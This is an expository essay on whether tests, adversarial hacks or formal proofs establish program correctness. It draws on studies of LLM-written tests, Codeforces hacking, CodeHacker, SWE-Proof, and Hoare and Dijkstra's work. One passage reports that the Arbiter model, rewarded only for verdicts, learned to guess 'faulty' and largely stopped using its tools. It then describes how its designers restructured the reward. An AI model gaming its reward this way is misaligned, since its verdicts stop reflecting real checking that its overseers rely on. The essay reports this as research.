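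In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated this work with AI-written tests. They used 318 faulty Java methods from a newer version of Defects4J and the corrected version of each. Eleven AI models, two of them in two modes, wrote more than 100,000 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected method and failed on the faulty one.

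The results depended on which version of the code the models saw. When they wrote tests from the corrected code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Mutation score correlated with bug detection equally strongly. Both correlations mostly held when the researchers compared suites of equal size. Within a single model's output, however, the correlations were weak, so a high score was weak evidence that one batch of tests was better than another. The comparison between models also has only 13 data points.

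When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, coverage no longer predicted which suites would detect the bug. The mutation score does not apply here, because mutation testing starts from tests that the program passes, and the program fails any test that exposes the bug.

Zhao and colleagues give an example of how tests go wrong in this setting. A Java method should return true when two pieces of text have the same characters, even if the program stores them differently. The faulty version returns false for "abc" stored in two ways. A model that read this code wrote a test requiring the method to return false. The test runs the faulty line, raises the coverage, and passes because of the bug. If someone repairs the method, the test will fail.

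The scores are therefore most useful for regression testing, where developers start with code they trust and want to catch later mistakes. They offer little help in judging whether new code is correct, as when a model has written both the program and its tests.

High scores can also hide particular gaps. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. Where the functions could receive such inputs, the tests tried negative numbers in only 23.8 percent of cases, empty inputs in 38.8 percent, and null inputs (missing values) in 34.8 percent. For true/false inputs, the average was above 93 percent. The tests also did little to check the code that handles exceptions, scoring 0.100 out of 1. People who write tests have the same bias towards ordinary inputs. This bias does limited harm if users also stick to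 ordinary inputs, as Hoare expected, but it leaves untested many of the edge cases where covert errors lie.

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 178 publications and found two problems still open across the field: whether the expected answers in AI-written tests are correct, and whether the tests detect faults.

### Comparing programs when no oracle exists

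Without a trusted solution or reliable expected answers, a tester can still ask a model for several programs and compare their outputs. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) define a measure based on this idea called incoherence, the probability that two programs sampled independently from the same model for the same task give different outputs on a random input. The model's error on the task is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output.

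Incoherence can be at most twice the error. When two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. If a model's programs disagree on 12 percent of inputs, its error on the task is therefore at least 6 percent. A tester can calculate this minimum without knowing any correct answers.

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks with trusted solutions. For each task, they sampled ten programs and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Of the tasks where comparison with the trusted solution revealed an error, disagreement between the samples also revealed one in 66 percent on HumanEval and 69 percent on MBPP. Ranking the models by disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness. Sampling more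 programs increased the detection rate. For GPT-4o on MBPP, it rose from 40 percent with two programs to 72 percent with ten and 81 percent with fifty.

Agreement among the samples is much weaker evidence than disagreement. On the MBPP tasks where the samples never disagreed, the average error was still 19 percent, compared with 30 percent over all tasks. All ten programs may contain the same mistake. If they all take the largest coin every time, for example, they will agree on the same wrong answers, and the tester will not detect the error.

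Valentin and colleagues can guarantee that a disagreement between programs is never a false alarm because they assume that each input has one correct output. If a contest problem allows several answers, two correct solutions might well disagree, so a tester would need a checker. Their definition of error also weights inputs by how likely they are in expected use, so a program that fails only on a very rare input has an error close to zero.

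## The case for attacking code that has passed

Some programmers start looking for counterexamples once a program passes its test suite. They want to know whether the program is correct, and any error makes it incorrect, even if Hoare is right that the errors left in a well-tested program seldom cause trouble.

### One input is enough

One input that a program handles wrongly is enough to prove the program incorrect, but testing alone can prove it correct only if the tester runs every legal input.

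Readers also do not have to trust the person or model that found a counterexample. A judge checks it the same way, usually in seconds, whether it took a week to find or was found by luck. If a reviewer only writes that the code looks wrong, readers have to decide for themselves whether the argument holds.

A search that finds no errors in a program can make it more likely that the program is correct, but does not prove it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted programs are faulty, and a search exposes half of the faulty ones. Of the 975 programs that remain, 25, or 2.6 percent, are still faulty, and nobody knows which. The real figure may be higher, because researchers usually measure how well a search works on known errors, and the remaining errors may be harder to find.

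Deng and colleagues encountered this asymmetry when they trained Arbiter. At first they rewarded the model only for correct verdicts. Since 85 percent of the training programs were faulty, it could do well by guessing. Its tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once, while its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent. In the final scheme, a correct verdict of "faulty" earns only 0.05 points, and an input that breaks the program earns 0.75. A correct verdict of "accepted" still earns a full point without evidence, because the model cannot produce comparable evidence for it.

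### Hacking as a contest rule

Contest organisers made the search for counterexamples part of the competition. In the 2023 tournament of Topcoder, a company that runs programming contests, competitors had 15 minutes in online rounds to challenge each other's code. A successful challenge earned 50 points, and the program's author lost all the points for that problem. The challenger lost 25 points if the challenge failed. The organisers then ran their system tests on the programs that had survived.

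On the contest site Codeforces, contestants can attack each other's programs while the round is still running. According to the rules posted by MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, the judge at first runs each program on a small number of "pretests". A contestant who passes them can lock the problem, giving up the right to resubmit, and then read the programs of others in the same group of about 40. A successful attack, or "hack", earns 100 points and an unsuccessful one loses 50. The site ignores hacks that use illegal inputs. Under both sites' rules, a hack gains points on average if its chance of success is above one in three.

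Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, collected the records of 1,002,339 hacking attempts on Codeforces:

| Result of the attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| The program gave a wrong answer | 31.4% |
| The program exceeded the time limit | 9.1% |
| The program did not fail | 39.2% |
| The input was invalid | 15.4% |

Crashes, excessive memory use and technical problems make up the rest. Hort and Moonen count 393,382 successful hacks, which is 39.2 percent of all attempts, but they report 42.1 percent, so one of their figures must be slightly off. Either way, about half of the hacks that the site ran against a program succeeded, well above the one in three needed to gain points.

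The published dataset contains 288,617 hacks on 5,578 problems. Hort and Moonen left out 104,765 successful hacks because Codeforces abbreviates long inputs in its records. Causing a time-out often requires a long input, so the dataset probably contains too few hacks that cause time-outs. It includes the source code of only 2,196 broken programs, because Codeforces does not allow crawlers to collect submissions.

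These hacks are a poor guide to how many errors a full test suite misses. Many were aimed at programs that had passed only the pretests, and the final tests might have caught the same errors an hour later. Hort and Moonen warn that some hacks may be easy because there were few initial tests. Um_nik, a contest author, wrote in 2024 that a Codeforces coordinator had asked for pretests equal to the final tests. Um_nik's impression, based on "exactly zero research", was that nearly all hacks during rounds now happen when the contest authors have overlooked one popular wrong solution. Codeforces has also introduced "uphacking", which allows hacks after a round has ended, and MikeMirzayanov hoped it would improve the tests.

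### Four ways to break a program

**Comparison with brute force.** The attacker writes a second program that is slow but simple enough to trust, such as one that tries every possible answer, then runs both programs on thousands of small random inputs and looks for differences. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, this quickly exposes the program that always takes the largest coin, because it makes 6 with three coins (4, 1, 1) instead of two (3, 3). The attacker needs no reference solution, but the slow program can't handle large inputs, and the comparison will miss an error that comes from misreading the problem if the attacker misread it in the same way.

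Arbiter used this method on a correct solution to the USACO problem "Photoshoot", in which a program must find the largest sum in any K × K square of a grid after each update. It found no difference on 100,000 random tests. It then calculated that the program would need at most 18.75 million steps, timed a large case at 0.088 seconds, and accepted the program.

To test boundary values, the attacker reads the constraints and tries the smallest and largest values they allow, alone and in combination. For example, Arbiter's 14-byte input for "Min Max Subarrays II" combines an array of length one with a bound of zero. Arbiter found the error in the first of its six turns and used later turns to confirm that the input was legal and that a valid array existed.

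**Inputs of the largest permitted size** can expose slow algorithms, numbers that overflow and recursion that runs out of memory. The shape of the input often matters as much as its size. One submission to the USACO problem "Hoof, Paper, Scissors Triples" scored 100 on the official tests, although it ends with a loop that runs c² times for each group of c cows with the same strategy. If 200,000 cows were each in a separate group, the loop would run only 200,000 times. Arbiter's counterexample, a four-line Python program that wrote the input file, put them all in one group, so the loop would have to run 40 billion times and the submission exceeded the time limit.

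**Inputs aimed at one program's logic.** Some errors are almost impossible to hit without reading the code. Programs that compare long strings, for example, often save time by comparing hashes, which are numbers calculated from the strings. A common formula turns the letters into numbers a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and calculates

h = (a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + …) mod p

If two different strings have the same hash, the program wrongly treats them as equal. An attacker who can see p and q in the code can look for such a pair. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find one.

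The first is to generate random strings until two have the same hash. If there are M possible hashes, about 1.18√M strings give an even chance of a match. For M of about four billion, that is 75,000 strings, and doubling that number raises the chance to about 94 percent.

For much larger values of M, the attacker starts by finding a suitable difference between the two strings. The hashes match if the differences between corresponding letters, d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, make d₀ + d₁q + d₂q² + … a multiple of p. For lowercase letters, each difference must also lie between −25 and 25. Finding such differences means searching for a short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and fast algorithms usually find one.

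Inputs chosen by an attacker generally catch more faulty programs than random inputs do. In their audit of AtCoder, Xie and colleagues allowed each method up to 50 inputs per problem and ran them on programs that the site had rejected. The share of programs caught by random inputs was 10.9 percentage points lower than the share caught by the official tests. The AI agents, which had not seen any of the programs, all came within 1.7 points of the official tests.

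### An attacker that first attacks its own tools

CodeHacker automates these attacks with a language model. It begins with the validator and the checker, because a mistake in either would invalidate the later results. Xie and colleagues had to drop 1,094 programs that their agents appeared to have broken, because every input that broke them was illegal.

The model writes a validator from the problem's constraints, then attacks it with an illegal input that it might accept and an unusual but legal input that it might reject. If either attack succeeds, the model adds the case to its instructions and writes a new validator. The process stops after a set number of failed attacks in a row.

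CodeHacker tests the checker in the same way, using a wrong answer that looks right and a right answer that looks odd. Because the model might be mistaken about which answers are right, the system uses only very small inputs, requires a step-by-step derivation, and has a second model check the result. People had to step in for less than 5 percent of cases, mostly on hard problems. For example, a validator may have to confirm that a graph contains a route through every point exactly once, which is itself difficult.

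These attacks exposed defects in CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems with tests and with programs labelled right or wrong. One problem allows values from 0 to 29, but its validator required values from 1 to 60, so no test could contain a zero. Another limits the input to 100,000 pairs of friends, but its validator allowed about two million, enough to make a correct program time out. A third asks for a phone number split by hyphens into groups of two or three digits, and its checker ignored stray spaces. The process ends with a failed search, so it can't prove that the final validator is right either. Shi and colleagues had people review every validator and checker that the process had changed.

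In the second phase, the model reads the target program and looks for weaknesses. It can run the program on small inputs to test a possible weakness, and use Python to count operations or check whether a number will overflow. It then writes a program that generates the full-sized input. Other parts of the system try extreme inputs and inputs that cause hash collisions. CodeHacker judges each hack much as UOJ does.

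Shi and colleagues tested CodeHacker on programs that had passed the CodeContests+ tests but failed the official Codeforces tests, so the programs' errors were covert under the first set of tests and overt under the second. CodeHacker broke 64.8 percent of these programs with the model DeepSeek V3.2 and 51.4 percent with GPT-5-Mini. Shi and colleagues used the GPT-5-Mini version to measure what each part contributed. Removing the step that reads the code and plans the attack lowered the rate only to 49.9 percent. Removing the hash attack lowered it to 51.0 percent, because few programs used the hashes it targets, though the attack broke every program that did.

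Removing the loop in which the model sees why an attempt failed and tries again caused the largest drop, to 46.6 percent. Some of the loop's benefit may come from the extra attempts. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B ten attempts at each program, attempts with feedback between them worked hardly better than independent ones.

### What the attacks did to datasets and trained models

Shi and colleagues added the successful inputs to the tests for 2,000 problems, half of which need a special checker. The share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 85.7 to 96.3 percent for problems that do not need a special checker, and from 84.0 to 96.1 percent for those that do. In each half, the tests let through about a quarter as many wrong programs as before, while the share of programs labelled correct that still passed fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. Experts checked 600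 of the new inputs and found that all were legal and exposed real failures.

This improvement is probably larger than it would be for new programs, because CodeHacker aimed its inputs at wrong programs in the same collection that Shi and colleagues then used to measure the tests.

On the problems with special checkers, correcting the validators slightly lowered the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected, from 82.18 to 82.08 percent. Some wrong programs had been failing only on illegal inputs, which made the old tests look better than they were.

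AI models also scored lower on the stricter tests. The share of problems that DeepSeek V3.2 solved on the first try fell from 83.3 to 81.6 percent. Gemini 3.0 Flash fell from 78.6 to 76.5 percent and GPT-5-Mini from 78.4 to 76.7 percent, which put GPT-5-Mini ahead of Gemini. Shi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-Mini is the more robust model, but the two were only 0.2 points apart on both sets of tests, which is too small a gap to support that.

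They also used the tests to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Codeforces problems, rewarding it only when its program passed every test. They trained one copy with the original tests and another with the strengthened ones, then evaluated both on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest tasks. The published percentages correspond to 122 problems solved on the first try before this training, 126 after training with the original tests, and 134 after training with the strengthened ones. The copy trained with the strengthened tests did better, but a difference of eight problems could easily be chance.

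### Whether such inputs matter in practice

A common objection, and a fair one against some attacks, is that nobody would enter such inputs in real use. An ordinary user, for example, will almost never type two strings that a program's hash confuses. Shi and colleagues included problems that rely heavily on hashing, but Xu and colleagues left them out for the related reason that breaking those programs usually means searching for a collision rather than finding a flaw in the reasoning.

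The objection is weaker against most other hacks. An array of length one with a bound of zero is an ordinary input, and the official tests still missed the error. The objection also fails wherever someone has a reason to cause trouble.

However, successful hacks do not measure how often any one program fails, no matter how many there are across a site. If an online shop miscalculates one order in ten million, its owner may reasonably decide that the error can wait. But a benchmark that reports how many programs are correct must count that program as wrong, however rarely it fails.

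A counterexample can also help a program's author repair it. Xu and colleagues found that after 786 of UOJ's 2,193 successful hacks, the author later submitted a program that passed all the tests, including the new one. The researchers can't say how many did so because of the hack. When they sent some hacks found by AI models to the live site, some students read the failing inputs and fixed their code.

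### What an attack costs

Xu and colleagues object to the cost of such attacks. In their experiments, making up to 20,000 attempts per program with a cheap model, GPT-OSS-120B, cost about $1 per program. UOJ receives roughly 100,000 submissions a year, so checking them all this way would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging.

The $1 average may underestimate the cost in everyday use. At the prices Xu and colleagues list, one attempt costs about $0.0006, so 20,000 attempts should cost about $12.50. Every program in that experiment was faulty, so stopping at the first success would explain the lower average. But a search on a correct program never succeeds, so it would run all 20,000 attempts. Still, a judge would need to attack only the programs that had passed, which may be far fewer than 100,000.

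Deng and colleagues report much lower costs for a single check:

| Model | Cost per check | Cost of 100,000 checks | Covert errors exposed in UOJ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.0007 | $70 | 20.1% |
| Arbiter | $0.0045 | $450 | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.29 | $29,000 | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.13 | $113,000 | 67.1% |

At $450, Arbiter would cost about as much as UOJ's ordinary judging, but one check misses about half of the covert errors. The table also leaves out part of the cost, because Deng and colleagues count only the text each model generates, and exclude the text it reads, the computers that run its experiments and hosting.

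Sharing the results of attacks saves work. UOJ needs to find each successful input only once, because it can reuse that input on every later submission. Xie and colleagues build one set of inputs per problem, so the amount of searching does not grow with the number of submissions. Their agents don't see the programs under test, so they can guess common mistakes but can't look up the constants in one contestant's hash function and build a collision for it.

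## The case for proof

A program may still be incorrect even if an attack finds no errors in it. Supporters of proof want an argument that covers every legal input, including inputs no tester would think of. They construct this argument from the text of the program, without running the program.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known case for proof in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he described a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to be right on all of them.

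Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can only test a sample, and the sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness must use the internal structure of the circuit or program. It follows, in his famous words, that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ..."

The remark does not apply when there are few enough inputs to try them all, such as the 65,536 possible inputs to a function of two 8-bit numbers. Faster machines have made it possible to test larger functions exhaustively. At ten trillion multiplications a second, testing Dijkstra's 27-bit circuit would take half an hour, but testing every pair of 64-bit numbers would still take about 10¹⁸ years.

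Dijkstra also worried about the size of programs. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about pᴺ. A program with 500 parts, each 99 percent likely to be correct, therefore has less than a 1 percent chance of being correct. Checks that are good enough for a small function may be far too weak for the parts of a large system.

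Alan Perlis disagreed at a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, arguing that a number of properly studied test cases would "exhaust the testing problem" (*Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton and Randell, 1970). He thought the difficulty was finding the right cases, and that a proof would follow from them. Dijkstra answered with a shorter version of his own earlier remark.

### A proof by hand

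The idea of proving programs correct goes back at least to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, treats that paper as the discovery of the subject. Twenty years after Turing, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare gave the rules that many later methods build on. Long afterwards, he asked how software had become so reliable without proof.

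Hoare writes P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All the numbers are non-negative integers.

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y <= r do
    (r := r - y; q := 1 + q)
```

To divide 17 by 5, the program subtracts 5 three times and stops with q = 3 and r = 2. The proof must show that for any x and y the program stops with x = r + y × q and r < y. It uses the loop invariant x = r + y × q, which is true before the loop starts and after every pass.

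1. Before the loop, r is x and q is 0, so r + y × q = x.
2. Suppose the invariant is true and the loop runs once more. The new value of r + y × q is (r − y) + y × (q + 1), which equals the old value, so it is still x. The loop runs only when y ≤ r, so r never becomes negative.
3. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, which means that r < y. The invariant is still true at that point.

These three steps cover every pair of numbers, and Hoare's fully formal version takes only 12 lines. But if y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever, which a tester who tried that input would notice immediately. The proof is still valid, because Hoare's notation describes the result only for runs that finish. Hoare called the property he had proved necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

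The specification can rule this out by requiring y > 0, and the proof must then show that the loop ends. The usual method, which Meyer explains in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes*, is to find a whole number, here r, that never goes below zero and gets smaller on every pass.

Even then, the proof shows only that the program will finish eventually. Dividing 10¹⁸ by 1 takes 10¹⁸ subtractions, or about 32 years at a billion a second. For the same task, Dijkstra proved correct a program that doubles the divisor until it exceeds x and then halves it step by step, which takes 120 passes. Both programs meet the same specification, so a proof of the right output does not distinguish them unless the specification also limits the running time. Such limits are possible; for binary search, Meyer gives a quantity that bounds the number of passes by a logarithm of the array's length.

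### Why no algorithm can always choose the right tests

Testers would not need proofs like this if they could always find the right cases, as Perlis hoped, but William Howden showed in 1976 that no algorithm can produce a reliable finite test set for every program and specification. A set is reliable for a given program if the program cannot pass it without being correct on every input. Every program has such a set. If the program has an error, one input that exposes it is enough, and if it has none, any set will do.

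No algorithm can produce, for every program, a reliable finite test set, meaning one that the program passes only if it is correct. To see why, suppose M is any program, and a second program receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and prints 1 if M has finished by then and 0 otherwise. If the specification requires the second program to print 0 every time, it is correct exactly when M never finishes. Running a reliable finite test set on it would therefore reveal whether M ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

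According to the survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), research then seems to have moved from ideal selection criteria to practical approximations. The survey also reports that reliability and validity, the two properties in Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem, are not independent, because every criterion has at least one of them for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no qualifying test set exposes. The program therefore passes all of these test sets, which makes the criterion reliable.

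Howden's result covers all possible programs, but testers who know more about their own program can do better. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set of programs. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of that set. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* avoids the general problem by testing only a program's control structure, and only where a finite-state machine can model it. Howden's result also does not apply to contest problems, because their constraints leave a finite number of legal inputs. The obstacle there is the time needed to try them all, as Dijkstra described.

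In 1982, Budd and Angluin distinguished two senses in which tests can demonstrate correctness. In the first, which Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) restate, the tests must show that the program is equivalent to its specification. In the second, which underlies mutation testing, the tests only have to rule out similar programs (neighbours) that behave differently.

Both notions involve the problem of deciding whether two programs are equivalent. If a set of tests ruled out every neighbour that behaves differently from the program, any neighbour that matched the program on those tests would be equivalent to it. A general method for finding such tests would therefore decide equivalence, which no algorithm can do for all programs. Mutation testers meet this problem whenever a mutant survives and they can't tell whether their tests are weak or the mutant behaves exactly like the original.

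### Doubts about proof

Perlis returned to the argument in 1979 with Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton, two of the originators of mutation testing. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only as colleagues read the proof, explain it to others, look for gaps and use the result in their own work. They argued that proofs of programs are so long and dull that few people would read them, and mistakes would survive. They also pointed out that someone has to turn informal wishes into a formal specification, and that no formal proof can show that this step is right.

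For years, they had little practical reason to change their minds. Hoare himself had called formal proofs "excessively tedious" and expected them to spread only after much better techniques appeared. In the mid-1980s, Bentley reported in *Programming pearls* that, with very few exceptions, there was "little more than talk about automated verification systems".

Much of the complaint about unread proofs no longer applies, because proof-checking software can now examine every step. People need to trust the checker, but they do not have to read the proof. Meyer reports machine-checked proofs of entire operating systems and of a library of about 8,000 lines. But somebody still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what users want, so the objection about informal wishes stands.

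James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof concerns an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, so no proof can guarantee how it will behave. Supporters of proof had already conceded much of this. Hoare wrote that if people proved the program, the compiler and the hardware design correct, confidence would be limited only by the reliability of the electronics. Dijkstra advised programmers to state exactly which properties of the machine their proofs rely on. His division program, for example, requires exact arithmetic on integers from 0 to 2x. Fetzer is right that only observation can confirm such assumptions about a real machine, but a proof that lists them shows what remains to be checked.

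### The proved program that overflowed

An assumption of this kind caused a famous failure of a proved program. Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. It is easy to get wrong, and Meyer shows five plausible versions that all fail. Bentley published a version with a proof in the 1980s, and he also tested it.

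Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that Bentley's program contained a bug. So did the version that Bloch had written for Java's standard library, where the bug remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The faulty line calculates the middle position:

```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

The formula is correct for mathematical integers, but a Java `int` cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose the array has 1.5 billion elements and the target value is near the end. On the first pass, `low` is 0 and `high` is 1,499,999,999, so `mid` is 749,999,999. The program discards the lower half and sets `low` to 750,000,000. On the second pass, `low + high` should be 2,249,999,999, but this exceeds the limit and wraps around to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is still negative, so the program crashes when it uses the result as an array index.

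The bug can occur only with arrays of about a billion elements or more. Bloch notes that such arrays were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the program but common at Google by 2006. *A survey of binary search* mentions a long debate over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type. If the library accepts an array of that length, the input is legal and the program is incorrect, so this was a covert error.

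Meyer quotes Bentley as calling the proof "still unfinished by some standards" because it did not show that the program was free of run-time errors such as overflow. Hoare's 1969 article had already treated overflow as something a proof must specify, and gave separate axioms for machines that stop, return the largest value or wrap around on overflow. If the proof had assumed Java's integer limit, it would have had to show that `low + high` never exceeds that limit, and would have failed at that line.

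The usual fix is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which gives the same answer without computing the large sum. Bloch also suggested a fix for C and C++, but it added the two signed numbers before converting the result, and the C standard does not define what happens when a signed sum overflows. Bloch corrected this in 2008 after a reader pointed it out. He concluded that programmers need both proofs and tests, though tests would have exposed the original bug only if someone had thought to use an enormous array.

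### Machine-checked proofs for 500 real issues

Most research on AI-written verified code has used small, separate exercises and given the model a formal specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied verification to 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI models repair open-source Python projects and hidden tests grade the repairs. The median reference patch (the known correct repair) adds four lines and removes two.

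One issue concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. For one style of histogram, it calculated the limits of the chart from a simplified set of points and cut off part of the drawing. The formal specification requires the smallest box around all the original points. Every point must lie inside the box, and each side must touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program could satisfy the specification by always returning an enormous box.

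The repair calls an existing function that supplies the points. Proving that function and everything it calls correct would take too much work, so Ma and colleagues assume as an axiom that, in the mode the repair uses, the function returns exactly the original points in their original order. The repair is a loop in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. An AI agent wrote a proof that the loop meets the specification, and Lean checked it.

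Ma and colleagues automated this process in a pipeline called BenchProofer and ran it with three verification systems: Lean, Velvet (which is built on Lean) and Nagini (which checks annotated Python). The agents that wrote the specifications could see the reference patch, the faulty code and the hidden tests. Each result then had to pass a series of checks, including these:

- The repaired version must verify, and the original faulty version must fail to verify.
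- Small changes to the repaired version should make verification fail, as in mutation testing.
- Each axiom must hold when the real function runs on random inputs and on inputs that an agent has chosen to break it.
- An executable copy of the verified program must agree with the patched Python code on at least 100,000 inputs.
- AI auditors search for correct code that the specification would reject and incorrect code that it would accept.

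All 500 issues passed under all three systems. Ma and colleagues also tried 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the patches are about ten times as large, and 242 passed. Most of the other 24 failed because the patch changed nothing the specification could describe, for example when it only renamed or moved code.

### What the audit of passing patches found

Without a specification or a verifier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced patches that passed the hidden tests for 425 of the 500 issues (85.0 percent). Ma and colleagues then had an AI auditor try to write a new test for each of these patches that the reference patch would pass and the model's patch would fail. The auditor succeeded for 134 of them, which lowered the score to 58.2 percent.

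The drop is 26.8 percentage points, or 134 of all 500 issues. Ma and colleagues also describe it as 26.8 percent of the patches that passed, but 134 out of 425 is 31.5 percent. The auditor found these cases by writing more tests, so they support attacking code at least as much as they support proof, although Ma and colleagues describe them in their abstract as cases that verification catches and tests miss.

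A patch that behaves differently from the reference patch is not always wrong. Suppose an issue asks for a function to stop crashing on empty input. The reference patch might return nothing, while the model's patch returns an empty list. If neither the issue nor the project's documentation settles which is right, a test that accepts only the first answer doesn't show that the model's patch is wrong. The test might also use an input that the function was never meant to accept, or one that the reference patch handles incorrectly. On UOJ, a hack has to pass a validator, and a checker allows for several right answers, but the audit's counting rule requires only that the reference patch pass the test and the model's patch fail it. The number of wrong patches could therefore be lower than 134, or higher if the auditor missed real errors.

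Ma and colleagues next varied what they gave the model. They also used EARS, a structured form of ordinary English, for comparison with the formal specifications. The table gives the percentage of the 500 issues that passed.

| What the model received or had to do | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Write its own specification first | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
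| Location of the repair | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Correct specification | 96.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 97.8 |
| Correct specification, with a proof or audit also required | 95.0 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 80.0 |

With a correct formal specification, the average rose from 85.0 to 95.1 percent. The specification also shows which functions to change, and that information alone raised the score to 88.2 percent. The rest of the gain does not seem to depend on formal logic, because the English version produced the highest score on the hidden tests. More likely, the specifications supplied details that the original issues had left open. The specification writers had seen the reference patch and the hidden tests, although Ma and colleagues screened the specifications to make sure they did not give away the repair.

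The last row of the table appears to favour formal specifications more strongly, but the proofs may not account for the whole gap. Requiring a proof lowered the average by only 0.9 points, while auditing the patches written from the English specifications lowered their score by 17.8 points. A verifier checks whether code meets the specification, which may permit several kinds of behaviour, whereas the audit rejects any patch it can distinguish from the reference. The models with formal specifications could also run the verifier as they worked. Putting the verified patches through the same audit would show how much of the gap is due to the proofs.

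### Specifications written by models

The model gained nothing when it had to write its own specification. It averaged 84.8 percent, compared with 85.0 percent when it worked directly from the issue. To find out why, Ma and colleagues had AI auditors examine specifications that the model had written without seeing the solution. Only 56 percent passed overall. The pass rate was 46.0 percent under Nagini, 60.0 percent under Velvet and 61.4 percent under Lean.

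The most common defect, found in 42.5 percent of the specifications, was leaving out part of what the issue required. A patch can provably satisfy such a specification and still get the missing part wrong. About 13 percent of the specifications contradicted the intended behaviour, so correct code could fail to verify. Almost none described the functions they covered so loosely that incorrect versions could pass.

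The specifications that the model wrote while repairing an issue were defective more often when the patch was also bad. When the patch failed the hidden tests, 92.3 percent of the specifications failed the audit, and even when the patch passed, 50.5 percent did.

The model did somewhat better when it was given the location of the repair. With the location, it passed 91.1 percent of the issues on average when it also wrote and verified its own specification, and 88.2 percent when it did not. The difference is about 15 issues, which is too few to show much, but it would make sense if the model's main difficulty is working out which functions the specification should cover.

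*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) reports similar limits on a smaller scale. The study had 24 models turn descriptions of 40 programs into preconditions, which define the legal inputs, and postconditions, which define the right outputs. No model got all 40 right, and the models did better on preconditions than on postconditions.

Their example of an incomplete postcondition is for a function that finds the largest number in a list. It requires only that the result be in the list, so it accepts every correct program but also one that returns the smallest number. A full postcondition also requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list.

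Prasetya and colleagues judged the models' conditions by running them on test cases. Adding automatically generated tests to their handwritten ones exposed wrong conditions that had passed the handwritten tests. A specification can therefore contain covert errors too, and a verifier that relies on it will accept programs with the same errors.

### Where the guarantee ends

Ma and colleagues identify three things that their proofs cannot establish. The first is that the formal specification captures what the person who reported the issue wanted, which no proof can show. The second is that each axiom accurately describes the existing function it stands for. The third is that the Python patch that actually runs matches the verified program.

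The number of axioms depends on the verification system. Nagini needed 264 for the 500 issues, Velvet needed 80, and Lean needed only 3 because it can usually define the existing function directly. But Ma and colleagues could not run the Lean and Velvet programs to compare them with the real code, so an AI agent first translated them into Python. They call this translation "the weakest link in the guarantee".

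The Matplotlib proof shows how the third boundary can matter. It treats coordinates as exact fractions, but computers usually store them as floating-point numbers, which include a value meaning "not a number". Fractions have no such value, so the proof does not cover lists of points that contain it. Bentley's proof had a similar gap between mathematical integers and computer integers.

Ma and colleagues use AI auditors and tests to check the boundaries. For the 500 issues, they compared the verified programs with the real code on 129.8 million inputs.

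## How many accepted contest programs and short functions are wrong

The effort that attacks and proofs deserve depends on how often test suites accept incorrect programs. Researchers have measured this rate most often for contest problems and short functions, because a full problem statement usually makes it clear whether an output is right.

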